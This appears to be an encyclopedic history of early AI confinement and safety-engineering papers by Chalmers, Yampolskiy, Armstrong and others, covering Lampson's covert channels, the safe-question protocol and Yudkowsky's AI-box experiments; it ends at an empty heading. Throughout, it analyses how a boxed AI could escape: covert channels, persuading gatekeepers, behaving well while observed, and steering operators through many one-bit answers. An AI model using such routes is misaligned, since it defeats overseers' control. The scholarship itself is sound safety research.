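# Early academic papers on AI safety engineering and AI confinement, 2010–2014

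## The debate in 2010 and the people who joined it

Between 2010 and 2014, a handful of researchers published academic papers on how people could keep control of an artificial intelligence much more capable than themselves. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, wrote or co-wrote most of them. He treated this as a problem of computer security and safety engineering, fields in which people design systems on the assumption that they will fail or be attacked. Three researchers at Oxford University examined a narrower proposal, an AI that could only answer questions. Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy then surveyed other writers' proposals.

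The Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit outside the universities, was the organisation most closely associated with the subject at the time. Some of the authors had ties to it, so it is not obvious whether their papers started a separate line of academic research or brought the institute's ideas into journals.

### Good's argument

The AI programs of 2010 were narrow. A program could beat any person at chess and be useless for everything else. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They admit that the real boundary between narrow AI and AGI may be less clean than their definition. A superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher David Chalmers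 (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first machine to surpass humans would be the last invention people ever need to make.

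Good attached a condition, which Nick Bostrom (2014) quotes in full in *Superintelligence*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends his quotation just before these words. They are the important part for the papers on confinement and safety engineering, because nothing in Good's reasoning makes a more intelligent machine more docile. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, reproduces a 1970 passage in which Good explains why being ready to cut the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Also in 1970, Good proposed an association to study the matter, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

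Most of the papers use the term "the singularity" for what Good called an intelligence explosion. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it with a popular book in 2005. Some writers use it loosely for any technological change too fast to predict. Chalmers uses it only for Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines.

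### Mailing lists, blogs and two institutes

Academics largely ignored Good's article when it appeared. Chalmers writes that the later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at Singularity Institute workshops, and he suspects that its speculative flavour put academics off. Muehlhauser traces many of the ideas to the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and hosted hundreds of discussions before the public writings of Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Among the academic exceptions, Chalmers lists work by Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. But in 2010, most of the material on controlling a superintelligence, as opposed to predicting one, was online.

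Many of the ideas in the debate were Yudkowsky's. He is a self-taught writer on AI who put his first essay on the singularity on the web in 1996. Chalmers discovered the term on Yudkowsky's website the following year. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000, by Yudkowsky with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original stated mission was to create a self-improving "Friendly" AI. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are, and remain, good for humans, and he set out the idea in a long web document in 2001. The institute had a mailing list (SL4, from 2000), an annual public conference (the Singularity Summit, from 2006) and, from 2009, the blog LessWrong, through which it also recruited.

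In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, took over the Summit, and on 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), officially to avoid confusion between the two organisations' names. MIRI (2013) also reported that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and it described its own priorities as shifting toward technical research. The institute was therefore moving closer to academic habits in the same years that the academic papers appeared, which makes it harder to draw a line between them.

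The other institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, was part of the University of Oxford. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded it in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future; it closed on 16 April 2024. AI was not its main subject at first. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that the early work centred on the ethics of human enhancement and that the small staff felt pressure to produce papers other academics would recognise. This changed around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI.

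People at the two institutes already knew each other. Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and contributed to the book of the same name, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. Sandberg counts the group blog Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006, as part of his institute's outreach. Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong.

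### Chalmers's article and the replies to it

Chalmers, then at the Australian National University and best known for his work on consciousness, had been interested in the topic since his student days. He credits an invitation to the Singularity Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York with making him think it through. He presented the argument in Oxford on 10 May 2010, in a lecture announced by the Oxford Martin School (2010), and published it the same year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

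Chalmers broke Good's reasoning into premises so that a sceptic would have to say which one was false. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human, which he labels AI+. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be superintelligence, or AI++. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research. The time limits are loose, with human-level AI expected within centuries and each later step within decades. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

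The argument for human-level AI rests mainly on the brain: if the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it. The step to AI+ requires only a method of building AI that people can extend a little further. Chalmers's argument depends most on the last step, to superintelligence, which requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander replied that the returns might diminish. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, argued mathematically that if each generation improves on the last by an exponentially smaller amount, the series approaches a limit and never reaches superintelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that his definitions already exclude this case, since they set a fixed minimum, δ, by which every generation must exceed the one before. This answers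 the formal objection, but Chalmers concedes that a critic may still dispute whether real machines could keep making steps of size δ.

The rest of Chalmers's article covered consequences, including how designers could make a good outcome more likely. He distinguished constraints on an AI's values from constraints on its surroundings. As part of the second category, he discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would confine early AI systems to a simulated world.

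The symposium's guest editor, Uziel Awret (2012), recalls in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue at a party that closed the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. They wanted replies from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others, and received enough to fill two issues of the journal in 2012. Chalmers counted 26 contributions. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, among them Yampolskiy, and one person from the Singularity Institute, Carl Shulman. About four of the articles endorsed the singularity as likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright.

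Only three of the 26 commentaries, by Hanson, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dealt mainly with how to get through a singularity safely. Far more argued over whether one would happen. Yampolskiy's security analysis of Chalmers's leakproof idea was therefore unusual even among these commentaries. McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought other dangers deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within the century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

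### The Thessaloniki conference

The debate gained a second academic venue on 3 and 4 October 2011, when the philosopher Vincent Müller held a conference on the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece. The organisers chose the 52 speakers by double-blind review. Most discussed older questions, such as whether thinking is computation and whether a mind needs a body. But in his report for *The Reasoner* (2011), Müller noted "a move towards respectability" for the singularity as a topic, and named the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yampolskiy in that connection.

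Three of the thirty papers in the conference volume, Müller (2012), *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, concern the control of advanced AI. Yampolskiy wrote two of them. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012) he reviews earlier proposals for handling a superintelligence. In the eight-page *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) he argues against machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral rules or moral judgement. Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute wrote the third, on the risks of an Oracle AI, an AI restricted to answering questions. A fourth paper, by Sandberg, is about whether whole brain emulation is feasible.

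Reviewers judged the papers twice, first as long abstracts and then in full, which was a stricter test than a blog post or an institute's own report would have faced. But the review was not entirely independent of people already interested in the subject. Müller held a fellowship at Oxford at the time, and Bostrom was an invited speaker and sat on the programme committee. The PT-AI conference page lists an Oxford programme on future technology among the sponsors, but not the Singularity Institute. Sandberg's history describes the Oxford programme as one of his institute's projects and says that Müller joined the institute because of it.

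### The authors and their papers

Six people wrote the most important of these papers. Yampolskiy took his doctorate at the University at Buffalo and specialised in behavioural biometrics, which identifies people by their behaviour, such as how they type or play a game. According to Nikola Danaylov (2013), who interviewed him, Yampolskiy had taught at Louisville since 2008, directed its Cybersecurity Lab and been a visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute. Joshua Fox, his co-author on safety engineering, was a software architect and a research associate of the institute; he had already argued with Shulman that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Sotala was a former MIRI researcher, according to the LessWrong announcement of the survey. Armstrong, a mathematician, joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2011 as a technical AI safety researcher. Sandberg, a neuroscientist by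 training, had worked there on enhancement and brain emulation, and Bostrom was its director.

The survey appeared twice, first as a technical report that Sotala (2013) announced in July 2013 and called the paper he was proudest of. The journal *Physica Scripta* received the revised text on 15 April 2014 and published it online that December, in a volume dated 2015. The dates of the Thessaloniki papers are even more confusing, with a talk in 2011, a book in 2012 and a copyright year of 2013, so authors cite the same paper under different years.

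| Date | Paper | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Yampolskiy, "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?" | Thessaloniki conference; Springer volume, September 2012 |
| October 2011 | Yampolskiy, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" | Same conference and volume |
| October 2011 | Armstrong, "Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI" | Same conference and volume |
| 2012 | Yampolskiy, "Leakproofing the Singularity" | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* 19 (1–2) |
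| 2012 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Thinking Inside the Box" | *Minds and Machines* 22 |
| 2012 | Yampolskiy and Fox, "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" | *Topoi*, online in 2012, in print in 2013 |
| July 2013 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" | MIRI technical report |
| 19 December 2014 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, revised survey | *Physica Scripta* 90 |

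### Four tests of a separate strand

Four questions help show how far these papers formed a separate line of research. They are a better guide than an author's university affiliation or friendship with someone at the Singularity Institute, which prove little about independence.

1. Where did the ideas come from? Yampolskiy could have taken his methods from computer security and engineering and still have taken the problem itself from Yudkowsky's essays, so methods and problem need separate answers.
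2. Who employed and supported the authors? Salaries count for more than honorary titles, and a grant or a published report falls somewhere between.
3. Whom did they cite, and who cited them? A separate strand should build on its own earlier papers and find readers outside the two institutes.
4. Did they reach different conclusions? If Yampolskiy and the Oxford authors recommended what the Singularity Institute already recommended, a different route to the same advice would be a weaker kind of separateness than a disagreement about what to build.

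## The AI confinement problem and the safe-question protocol

Yampolskiy (2012) wrote *Leakproofing the singularity* for the symposium on Chalmers's article. The paper restated the idea of a leakproof singularity, in which early AI is sealed in a simulated world, as a problem in computer security. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had posed this problem in 1973, when he asked how someone who runs another person's program can be sure that it is not secretly passing information to its author.

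### Lampson's customer, service and owner

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a computer shared by many people. One program, the customer, calls another, the service, and gives it data to work on. For example, a firm's accounting program might call a tax calculator from an outside supplier. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not shared. But the service could still do its work badly, leaving the customer with wrong results as evidence for a compensation claim. It could also send the customer's data to the service's owner, usually without the customer ever finding out. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted rules that would stop any program from leaking data, including one whose author meant to cheat, even if the rules might stop some programs from working.

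Some of the leaks on his list are obvious. A service with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it, and a service that can write files can leave the data where the owner will look. Others use things that nobody thinks of as a means of communication. For example, the service can encode data in the amount of the bill its owner receives. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer) but does not eliminate it. The service can also vary its load on the computer while another program measures the changes in speed. That signal is noisy and slow, but codes from information theory can carry a message through it reliably as long as the service has some effect on the machine, however small.

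Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information to the owner but can carry more than they should. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. This would work but is impractical, because a program can hardly run without the operating system, and even routine requests to it can produce a signal. So Lampson allowed a confined program to call others that were also confined or that the customer trusted. The customer has to trust the operating system, which must therefore block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and he did not expect anyone to find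 a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His case that confinement is feasible assumes that his own list, which contained every kind of channel he could think of, is complete.

He proposed blocking the remaining channels by letting the customer decide what goes into them, a principle he called masking. He admitted that letting customers write their own bills sounds absurd, but purchase orders work this way: the supplier publishes its prices, the buyer computes the amount, and the supplier can refuse the order. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce the customer's choice, perhaps by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk activity, which can use a lot of computing resources. A customer who can tolerate a small leak can use fewer resources by only limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

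MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, argued for early research on AGI by citing covert channels as a precedent, since researchers had studied them successfully decades before anyone saw them in the wild. The comparison is a little generous, because Lampson was writing about shared computers that already existed, where other people could look for his channels, while nobody in 2012 had a superintelligence to examine.

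### Chalmers's sealed virtual world

Chalmers had presented his proposal in a talk in October 2009. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he compared four ways of making machines more and more intelligent. He considered direct programming "really hard", learning still hard, and brain emulation difficult to extend further. He favored simulated evolution, in an environment that people would design to run faster than nature. He thought this was the most plausible route, and also the safest, because it would happen in a virtual reality that people had created and could monitor.

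In the published article, Chalmers recommends keeping early AI in virtual worlds, whether or not it comes from evolution. An AI with a body would compete with people for space and energy, and could physically harm them. In a virtual world it could act freely without directly affecting ours, while people observed its behavior in many environments. Ideally, designers would write the laws of the simulated world so that nothing anyone did inside it could cause a leak. His slogan for this was "no red pills", after the pill that lets a character leave the simulation in the film *The Matrix*.

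Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useless to people unless it affects them somehow, and they must at least be able to observe it. But anyone who observes a virtual world takes information out of it.

Even a little information matters, because the observers can let the AI out. They will presumably have some way to connect it to the internet or to machinery, since many of the benefits depend on such access. An AI more intelligent than any human could try to persuade them by describing the diseases it would cure and the people it would save from dying in the coming months. A superintelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Chalmers refers here to Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which a person playing the AI tried to talk another person into letting it out. Even without a conversation,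 an AI that had read human texts could model its observers' minds and behave in whatever way would lead them to release it.

Chalmers concluded that people would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, so they should not talk to the AI or tell it about themselves. Even then, the simulated world would contain evidence about its designers, because every design has its quirks. A superintelligence might find these, or it might try out escape strategies in case somebody had designed its world. He thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence that wanted to leave.

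He still recommended virtual worlds for AI at or somewhat above the human level, which he thought had a reasonable chance of containing such systems for an initial period. If the systems had bad properties, people could leave them isolated. Deleting them might be unacceptable, because it would amount to genocide if they were conscious, but people could slow the simulation down and try other designs in other worlds. If the systems looked helpful, people could remove the barriers gradually, first allowing limited communication and later giving the AIs bodies and access to their own code.

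The computer that runs the virtual world limits how fast and how capable the AIs inside it can become, and simulating physics in detail would take enormous computing power. A design that needs less power would have simple physics and run the AIs' minds as separate processes outside the simulated world. These AIs would find it harder to study and improve themselves. They would probably also believe that mind and body are separate, since they would find no brain if they looked inside their bodies. Chalmers thought that a slower intelligence explosion might not be bad.

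The weak point of the plan is the inspection. Observers can catch an AI that behaves badly in a simulation, but good behaviour there is weaker evidence that the AI is safe. Chalmers mentions that hints of design in the simulation could help an AI escape. They could also spoil the test, because an AI that suspects it is being observed has a reason to behave well until it is released, whatever its goals. And an AI that knows nothing about human beings, as his rules require, could not help them with medicine or most other things they care about.

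### Yampolskiy's definition

Yampolskiy adapts Lampson's definition of confinement to AI. He defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in a restricted environment so that it cannot exchange information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, without permission from a "confinement authority". He says an AI that violates the confinement protocol has "escaped".

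The article's definition comes from operating-system security, and a philosophy journal provided the occasion for writing it. Yampolskiy also chose "AI-Box" and "Oracle AI" as keywords, terms from the debate that Yudkowsky and the Oxford researchers were already having.

Under this definition, an AI has escaped if it gets even one unauthorised message to someone outside, even if the program never leaves its computer. Lampson's service escaped confinement in the same sense when it padded a bill. The definition also covers information going in, which Chalmers had worried about but Lampson had not.

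The definition is less clear about an AI that persuades the confinement authority to release it. Taken literally, the release is authorised, so the AI has not broken confinement. An AI that gives a permitted answer with disastrous results has not escaped either. The definition treats the authority as fixed and outside the problem. This is normal in computer security, where an administrator sets the rules and software enforces them, but a superintelligence could try to influence its administrator.

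### When the confined program can reason

Lampson meant his rules to hold against any program, so in principle a clever program does not break them, but it does make them much harder to apply. A dishonest service uses only the tricks its owner thought of and wrote into it, so blocking every channel an expert can think of is a reasonable defence. That defence is poor against a superintelligent AI, which could search for channels itself and would be better at finding them than the people who listed the ones to block.

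Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing in memory from one call to the next. Ordinary programs can easily meet this condition, but an AI that is supposed to learn or improve itself cannot unless its operators reset it after every question and give up whatever it would have learned.

The recipients of the output also differ. In Lampson's problem, the service's owner wants the customer's data and has agreed on a code with the service for leaking it. A confined AI may have no such partner outside. Its guards read its output, and a hidden message is useless if nobody decodes it. But the AI may not need one, because an answer that the guards asked for and fully understand may still lead them to do what the AI wants. The channel then includes the guards' judgement, which an operating system cannot protect by adding noise.

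Later researchers made this a central difficulty. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that the box is perfect and points out that the AI can still act on the world through its answers, perhaps by social manipulation, bribery or blackmail. Yampolskiy also considered information that harms whoever learns it. In his example, the AI tells a religious guard about contradictions in his scripture that he had never noticed, and the guard begins to question his beliefs and the purpose of his life.

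Masking also stops working here. A customer can compute a bill in advance and so decide what the owner will receive, but the operators of an AI ask it a question because they do not know the answer, so they cannot decide beforehand what it will be. That leaves Lampson's less demanding option of limiting how much the channel can carry, and Yampolskiy built his protocol around a very tight limit. However, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which treats Yampolskiy's article as an extension of Lampson's problem, argues that limiting the information that gets out need not limit the harm, because agents that reason strategically can use a tiny capacity for whatever does the most damage.

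### The safe-question protocol

Yampolskiy ranked ways of communicating with a confined AI on a scale from unrestricted communication to none. Unrestricted communication would give the AI all the opportunities for persuasion that Chalmers described. With no communication, the AI would be of no use to people. Yampolskiy chose a level in between, where people may ask questions but the AI can only select from answers they have fixed in advance.

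People may ask the confined AI only what Yampolskiy called safe questions. A question is safe if a human could find the answer without help from a superintelligence. It should also have two possible answers that people consider equally likely, so that the reply fits into a single bit. A group of experts would review each question before anyone put it to the AI.

Each condition removes a different danger:

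- With fixed answers, the AI cannot make promises, threats or arguments. It has no words of its own, and the guard in Yampolskiy's example would never hear about the contradictions.
- If people could find the answer themselves, the AI can save them time but cannot give them an ability that they would otherwise lack. They can also find out later whether it told the truth.
- The requirement of equal likelihood limits how far one answer can change people's plans. Suppose that the experts are 99 per cent sure of a "yes". If the AI replies "no" and they believe it, it has sent them down a path that they would have taken only one time in a hundred. With an even question, they might just as well have ended up on either path by tossing a coin.
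- A one-bit reply leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

Yampolskiy proposed further layers of protection around the questions. All supervision, maintenance and interaction with the AI would go through unintelligent programs that had no option to release it. The AI could not flatter or frighten such a program, but the program might have exploitable faults, and people would still write the questions and act on the answers. He also wanted the AI's designers to obscure its source code and hardware from it, and to give it the important modules only in homomorphically encrypted form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. The AI could then run these modules, and even use them to improve itself, but could not read them to analyse how it worked.

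One reader of the article asked why anyone would encrypt only the important modules if the encryption worked. A likely reason is speed. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had only published the first scheme that could handle arbitrary calculations on encrypted data in 2009, and it was far too slow for a large program.

Yampolskiy believed that the protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it. This is the right standard to aim for, since security engineers have long assumed that an attacker will learn how a system works, and a rule that allows one of two answers does not depend on secrecy. But his claim applies to a correctly implemented protocol. The AI would still run on a physical machine whose response time and power use could leak information, and Lampson had doubted that anyone could list every channel in even a moderately complex system.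 Yampolskiy could therefore hope to verify the rule about answers, but building a machine that obeyed it remained an open engineering problem.

### Two possible cures for cancer

Yampolskiy illustrated a safe question with a scientist who has two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test without the AI's help, and the scientist thinks them about equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy argued that the answer, like a very lucky guess on a multiple-choice test, could speed up progress but could not change the outcome, because humanity would still get the cure three years later if the scientist started with the wrong one.

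If we also assume that exactly one of the cures works, a scientist who chooses by coin toss waits three years half the time and six years half the time, or 4.5 years on average. An honest AI that knows the answer reduces the wait to 3 years, while a hostile one extends it to 6 by recommending the wrong cure. A single bit from the AI can therefore shorten or lengthen the wait by a year and a half compared with the coin toss. For a disease that kills millions of people every year, the delay would be a catastrophe, and nobody could tell whether the AI or chance had caused it.

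The size of the effect depends on the assumption. If each cure has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, there is a one-in-four chance that both work, in which case the order doesn't affect the wait. The table's right-hand column gives the average wait when at least one cure works.

| How the scientist chooses | Exactly one cure works | Independent chances, at least one works |
|---|---|---|
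| By tossing a coin | 4.5 years | 4 years |
| On an honest AI's advice | 3 years | 3 years |
| On a hostile AI's advice | 6 years | 5 years |

So whether to ask at all depends on how much the scientist trusts the AI. If the AI is honest with probability *p*, and exactly one cure works, the expected wait is 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p* years. This is shorter than the 4.5 years expected from a coin toss only when *p* is more than one half. The protocol was supposed to make an untrustworthy AI useful, but in this example, following the advice of an AI that is more likely to be hostile than honest is worse than tossing a coin. A laboratory with enough money could instead test both cures at once and have the working one in three years, without asking the AI.

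The advice becomes much more valuable when there are more candidates. If only one of 1,000 possible cures works, testing them one at a time in random order would take about 1,500 years on average. An honest AI could cut this to three years with ten yes-or-no answers, which are enough to identify any one of 1,024 items. A hostile AI that pointed to a useless candidate would waste three years before the scientists gave up on its advice and returned to a random order. This would lengthen the expected wait by only a year and a half. With these numbers, the question would be worth asking even if the chance that the AI was honest were only one per cent.

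But the main danger is then a harmful cure rather than delay. Suppose one of the 1,000 candidates cures cancer but causes some terrible harm that takes thirty years to appear. Scientists choosing at random would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting with it. A hostile AI could name it immediately, the trials would succeed, and the scientists would stop looking. The condition that people could find the answer themselves is also rather weak here, since it would take them 1,500 years.

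### Twenty questions

A protocol that approves questions one at a time can miss what the answers convey together, as with the ten answers in that example. Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of different messages that an AI can send, so ten answers can carry any of 1,024 messages and twenty can carry any of 1,048,576. Twenty answers would spell only about four letters of plain text, but they could pick out one entry from a list of a million that the sender and receiver had agreed on beforehand. Lampson's owner would know such a list, but a confined AI may have no receiver who does.

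The number of answers matters even if nobody is looking for a hidden code in them, because the operators act on them. Compared with a coin toss, one answer to an evenly balanced question can at most double the chance of any particular result. Twenty answers can increase it by a factor of up to 1,048,576, so the AI can reliably steer people into a sequence of decisions that coin tosses would produce about once in a million attempts. None of the individual answers need look strange, because the protocol requires both possible answers to each question to be equally likely.

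The reviewing experts would therefore have to judge whole series of questions, including questions nobody has thought of yet. Operators could help by setting a lifetime limit on questions, by resetting the AI after each one so that it could not follow a plan, or by mixing in questions to which they already knew the answers. Known-answer questions would catch an AI that lies at random, but they would do little against one that can recognise them or that answers truthfully until a lie is worth telling. Each precaution would also make the AI less useful.

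### Few useful questions, and pressure to relax the rules

A reader who discussed the article online doubted that anyone could construct a safe question for a non-trivial case. The conditions are hard to meet together. People must be able to find the answer themselves, yet have no idea which answer is right, and still care enough to consult a superintelligence. Yampolskiy's example of the scientist meets them because the hard part is already done, since somebody has found two promising cures for cancer and knows how to develop and test both. Most of the value of a superintelligence would lie in proposing the candidates or explaining why a tumour grows, and a fixed list of answers cannot include an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

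Safe questions could still be useful despite this objection. Research programmes, hospitals and governments often have to choose between two costly options that they understand equally well, and a reliable tie-breaker would be valuable. But this would be a small fraction of what people want from such a machine, and the operators would know it. Later work kept the fixed answers and relaxed the other conditions. The "low-bandwidth" design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* requires only that people know, or strongly suspect, that each answer in the fixed set is safe.

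The same reader asked how the protocol would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to loosen the constraints little by little. The AI could do this by answering correctly, without sending any forbidden message. After a hundred correct answers, it would seem petty to insist on two options when ten would save a month of work, and after another hundred someone would ask for a paragraph of explanation. A patient hostile AI would have good reason to answer correctly during this period, so its record would look the same as an honest AI's. Chalmers's plan has the same weakness, since he proposed to remove the barriers in stages once an AI looked helpful.

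Chalmers warned that financial, intellectual and military competition could lead people to ignore safety constraints of every kind. A company that let its AI output only one bit at a time would be competing with companies that let theirs write freely. In a later paper, *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, Armstrong and Yampolskiy accept that people who question a confined AI remain open to traps and social engineering, and may come to depend on it. They still consider such a system strictly safer than an AI that acts freely in the world, and propose further precautions.

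In 2012, Yampolskiy thought it unlikely that anyone could confine an AI securely for long, and hoped that the protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a better answer. By that standard, the protocol is a reasonable first precaution, because an AI that can only choose between two answers has far fewer ways to manipulate people than one that can talk to them. But the delay lasts only as long as the operators are content with very little help from the AI. Yampolskiy's rules limit what the AI may say, but the people who decide whether to keep those rules have the most to gain from dropping them.

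## Arguments over whether a superintelligence could be confined

Yampolskiy hoped only that confinement would provide some extra time, and most earlier writers doubted even that. In the paper he gave at Thessaloniki, he reported a general consensus that people could not keep a superintelligence confined. That view drew heavily on a thought experiment by Vernor Vinge and a few role-playing sessions in which Yudkowsky pretended to be an AI. A mathematical argument for the same conclusion followed in 2021.

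### Vinge's prisoner

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler had argued in the 1980s that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and safely study and use their results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

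At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the jailers. A guard who goes home for sixteen hours leaves the prisoner alone to think for some 1,800 years. The prisoner has only a sped-up human mind, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He expected strong superhumanity to be profoundly different, since a dog's mind would probably not reach a single human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog. He therefore meant the example as a minimum, because a strong superintelligence could certainly escape if a fast human could.

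But speed gives the prisoner more time to plan without giving it more information about its jailers. If a jailer takes a minute to answer a message, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply. The jailers can also pause a program when nobody is watching it, or restart it from a saved copy, which they cannot do to a person in a house. The escape also depends on the prisoner being able to send advice in its own words, which Yampolskiy's safe-question protocol does not allow.

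Vinge's other argument, which is harder to answer, was that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than unrestricted machines, and that competition would lead people to build the more dangerous ones. He was writing about rules built into the machine's mind, but Chalmers later raised the same worry about safety constraints of every kind.

### The AI-box experiments

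Yudkowsky often heard the proposal to seal an AI in a box. His standard reply was that people are not secure and a superintelligence would persuade them to let it out. Sceptics usually objected that someone who had firmly decided to refuse could go on refusing. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this in a private text chat of at least two hours, in which he would play the AI and the sceptic would play a gatekeeper with the power to release it. If the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

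Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both released Yudkowsky. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more trials, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He won one, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

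At first the only rules were secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second trial, and says he had already followed its rules for the AI's player. The AI's player may promise anything within the story but may not offer the gatekeeper money or any other real-world inducement. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase does not count, because he must actually decide to let the AI out. The gatekeeper may be as stubborn or illogical as he likes, but he has to keep talking and may not consult anyone else. The AI's player also decides the results of any test of the AI, so the gatekeeper cannot declare, for example, that its cure for cancer killed the patients.

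Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who knew what had happened would decide it would never have worked on them. His only hint in the essay is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

The trials did prove Russell and McFadzean wrong. They had said that they could not imagine being persuaded, but both gave in to an ordinary human in a text chat. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive, and would have longer than two hours. It would also have ways out that the rules denied Yudkowsky, such as handing over the blueprint for a machine that would free it once built.

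The trials are much weaker evidence of how often guards would fail. Even if Yudkowsky had picked his gatekeepers at random, three releases in five would fit a true rate anywhere between roughly 15 and 95 per cent. His stated policy was to play only against people who seriously proposed boxes and could not imagine being persuaded, but the gatekeepers in the last three trials struck him as merely curious. They also had thousands of dollars to lose, which may be why two of them held out, and a real guard would believe that far more than money was at stake. *AI boxing containment*, a LessWrong reference page, also mentions 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who talked his way out in many but not all of them.

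Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers might have thought that a release would make a better story or lead others to take the risk from AI seriously. The rules barred Yudkowsky from offering such real-world reasons, but outsiders have only the players' word that he obeyed them. Secrecy also keeps others from learning how to prevent the failure.

In the trials, one person alone could decide to open the box, which a careful laboratory would avoid. Yudkowsky suggested that others try variants, such as requiring the AI to persuade a majority of a committee or letting guards report the AI's secret conversations to each other.

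### Yampolskiy's criticism and the reply

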